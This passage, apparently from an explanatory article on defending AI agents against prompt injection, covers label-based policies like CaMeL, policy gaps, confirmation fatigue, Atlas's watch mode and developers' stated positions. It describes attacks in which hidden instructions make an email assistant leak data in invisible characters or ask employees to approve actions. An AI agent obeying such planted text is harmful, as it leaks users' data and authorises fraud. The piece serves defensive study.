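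Endorsement has a similar weakness. If the bookkeeper endorses a long email without noticing a planted line, she authorises that line too. Reading one email carefully is easier than judging ten separate requests, but a mistake can have larger consequences.

### False data and faulty policies

A policy can require the account number to come from the supplier register, but the total has to come from the invoice. If an attacker changes £480 to £4,800, the label won't reveal the change, because the total on a genuine invoice is also labelled as coming from outside. The firm needs to compare the total with another record, such as a purchase order. A new supplier isn't in the register yet, so someone has to check its first account number another way. If an attacker has already altered the register, the false account number will carry a trusted label.

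Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the same problem in an email assistant. When a user asks it to reply to a message from an attacker, the plan correctly includes searching for information and sending a reply. A hidden instruction could lead the reading model to put sensitive details in that reply, written in invisible characters. CaMeL could block this if the details had the right labels and the policy covered them.

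Kolluri and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only when the data has appropriate labels and the policies are correct. Policies can easily have gaps. A firm might let its assistant email employees without approval, since no data would leave the firm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could then have the assistant ask an employee to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. Two harmless commands can also be dangerous together. An agent that may search for files and move them could find confidential ones and put them in a public folder.

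### Users who approve everything

Most of these systems ask a person to decide when the rules can't. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent requests start approving them without reading them. Meta cites the same behaviour as one way an agent that follows the Rule of Two can still fail.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a computer. If an attacker has forged a record, the explanation on the screen may repeat the false details. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user labels for where each piece of data came from, since an attacker can't change them. A message such as "this account number came from the invoice, not the register" would give the bookkeeper a specific reason to call the supplier.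 Kolluri and colleagues have not yet designed or tested such a display.

In October 2025, OpenAI tried another form of supervision in its Atlas browser, a "watch mode" that was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user moved to another tab. Willison tested it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent seemed to keep running on both. He preferred Atlas's "logged out mode", which doesn't rely on anyone paying attention because the agent browses without access to the user's accounts.

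### The developers' positions

When OpenAI launched Atlas, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". The company has since greatly improved its models' resistance through training, but it also advises customers to restrict what agents can do. OpenAI's August guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

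Google researchers Díaz, Kern and Olive took a similar view in a 2025 paper on the company's approach to agent security. They acknowledge that current models do not rigorously separate instructions from untrusted text and that more autonomous agents need stronger controls. Willison quotes these points but criticises other passages for asking developers whether their agent can clearly distinguish instructions from untrusted text, as if this were possible.

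Anthropic's 2026 results show that it makes its models more resistant to prompt injection and also adds safeguards around them, but they don't show whether Anthropic thinks training can solve the problem.

Meta presents its Rule of Two as a stopgap until prompt injection can be detected reliably. David C doubts that it ever will be, and advises against using language models in systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
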